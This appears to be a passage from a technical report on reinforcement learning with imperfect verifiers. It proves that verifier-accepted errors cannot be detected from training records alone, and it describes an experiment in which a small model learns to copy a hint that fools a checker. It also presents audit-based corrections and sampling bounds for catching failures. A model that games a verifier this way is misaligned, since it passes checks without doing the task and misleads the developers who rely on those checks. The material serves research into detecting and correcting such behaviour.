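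Targeted examples restored missing behaviors in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* and in Jang and colleagues' experiments. The rated responses can themselves be used as training data, for example as DPO pairs in which a question is the preferred response.

Demonstrations have to suit the model's current behavior, unlike the corrections of outdated answers that Kumar and colleagues tested. The effect of demonstrations also will not last if the reward model still scores questions lower than direct answers.

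### Errors that a verifier accepts

Automatic checks can also make the opposite mistake of rewarding bad behavior, for instance when code passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no one can detect such errors from the training record alone. They assume that the verifier, the program that checks responses, accepts every correct response, so the only uncertainty is which accepted responses are wrong.

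Imagine two worlds with the same prompts, initial model, verifier and random draws. In one, every response the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The model's first response, its reward and the resulting update are the same in both worlds, so every later response is the same too. An alarm that uses only the training record will therefore go off in both worlds or in neither, which means it either raises a false alarm or misses the errors. This holds even if the record includes every probability and gradient. Similarly, a bandit learner that never tries an arm gets no data on that arm's reward.

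A developer who knows that some accepted responses are wrong still can't tell from the record which ones, or use the record to train in a way that is guaranteed to reduce errors without losing correct responses. If the correct accepted responses were wrong and the wrong ones correct, the record would be the same, but any change that had reduced errors would now reduce correct responses. These results rule out guarantees that hold no matter which accepted responses are wrong. A developer who knows more about the task, such as that a sorting program must never lose an item, can rule out some of these possibilities.

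Accepted errors can also become more common as the reward rises. Moya and colleagues give an example with one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. If the error starts out more probable than the correct response, training increases the error's share of accepted responses, even though both earn the same reward.

### Correcting the policy with audited labels

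Audits supply the missing information by checking whether accepted responses are correct. The simplest way to use them, raw audit correction, changes the model's parameters to make known errors less likely. This can also make correct responses less likely, because they depend on the same parameters. Projected audit correction first removes the part of the change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.

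Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, A and B. Raising A by one unit makes correct responses 3 percentage points more common and accepted errors 1 point more common. Raising B by one unit makes correct responses 1 point less common and accepted errors 1 point more common. Raw correction lowers A and B by one unit each, which reduces both accepted errors and correct responses by 2 points. Projected correction lowers only B, because changing B does not affect total acceptance. Accepted errors then fall by 1 point and correct responses rise by 1 point.

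Moya and colleagues prove that projected correction reduces errors and increases correct responses if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for errors. The proof assumes exact calculations and audits that cover every accepted error. In practice, developers can audit a random share of accepted responses and weight each error they find by the inverse of its probability of being audited. If they audit a quarter of the responses, each error counts as four.

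The experiment tested both corrections on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The model first trained on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then went through 20 rounds of GRPO. The table shows average results on test prompts over five runs.

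| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with raw correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with raw correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

GRPO alone raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while nearly eliminating correct answers. With projected correction, an average of 72 audits per run was enough to prevent this. Projection made little difference to the final result, where raw correction was slightly ahead, but it worked faster. With full auditing, 85.0% of responses to a separate set of prompts were correct after five rounds of projected correction, compared with 65.6% for raw correction.

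This was an easy test for audits. The hint encouraged one obvious kind of error, the auditors were always right, and the model was very small. A large model that makes many kinds of subtle error might need far more audits.

The method works because the model still produces the errors, so random audits of accepted responses will eventually find one. But if the assistant no longer asks clarifying questions, audits won't find any, even if the developer checks every response. Auditing only accepted responses also can't show that a verifier wrongly rejects good ones, a possibility that the theory excludes by assumption. To catch an undervalued behavior, developers would have to audit rejected responses while the model still produces that behavior. Once the model stops, they need responses from other sources.

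Accepted errors can nearly eliminate good behavior. After training with GRPO alone, 2.2% of responses were correct, so about 16% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one correct response. With another starting mixture, the rate fell to 0.5%, and only about 4% of groups would contain one. The longer developers wait to start auditing, the fewer correct responses remain for training to reinforce.

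### How many checks are enough

If a random sample of m responses contains no failures, the failure rate can still be above zero. A failure rate of q would produce no failures with probability (1 − q)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/m. The bound is about 1% after 300 responses without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000. An assistant that handles a million conversations a day could show no failures in 300 sampled responses and still fail in 10,000 of those conversations.

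The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If 1% of conversations contain an ambiguous request, 300 random conversations include about three of them. Finding no failures in three cases shows only that the failure rate for ambiguous requests is below 63%. To get that bound down to 1%, the developer has to check about 300 ambiguous requests. Reviewers must also count it as a failure when the assistant answers directly but should have asked a question, because a lucky guess will pass if they judge only whether the answer is acceptable.

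The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to about 6/m, or 2% after 300 checks. In the summary study that Casper and colleagues cite, reviewers missed more than half of the critical errors, so even 6/m would be too low there.
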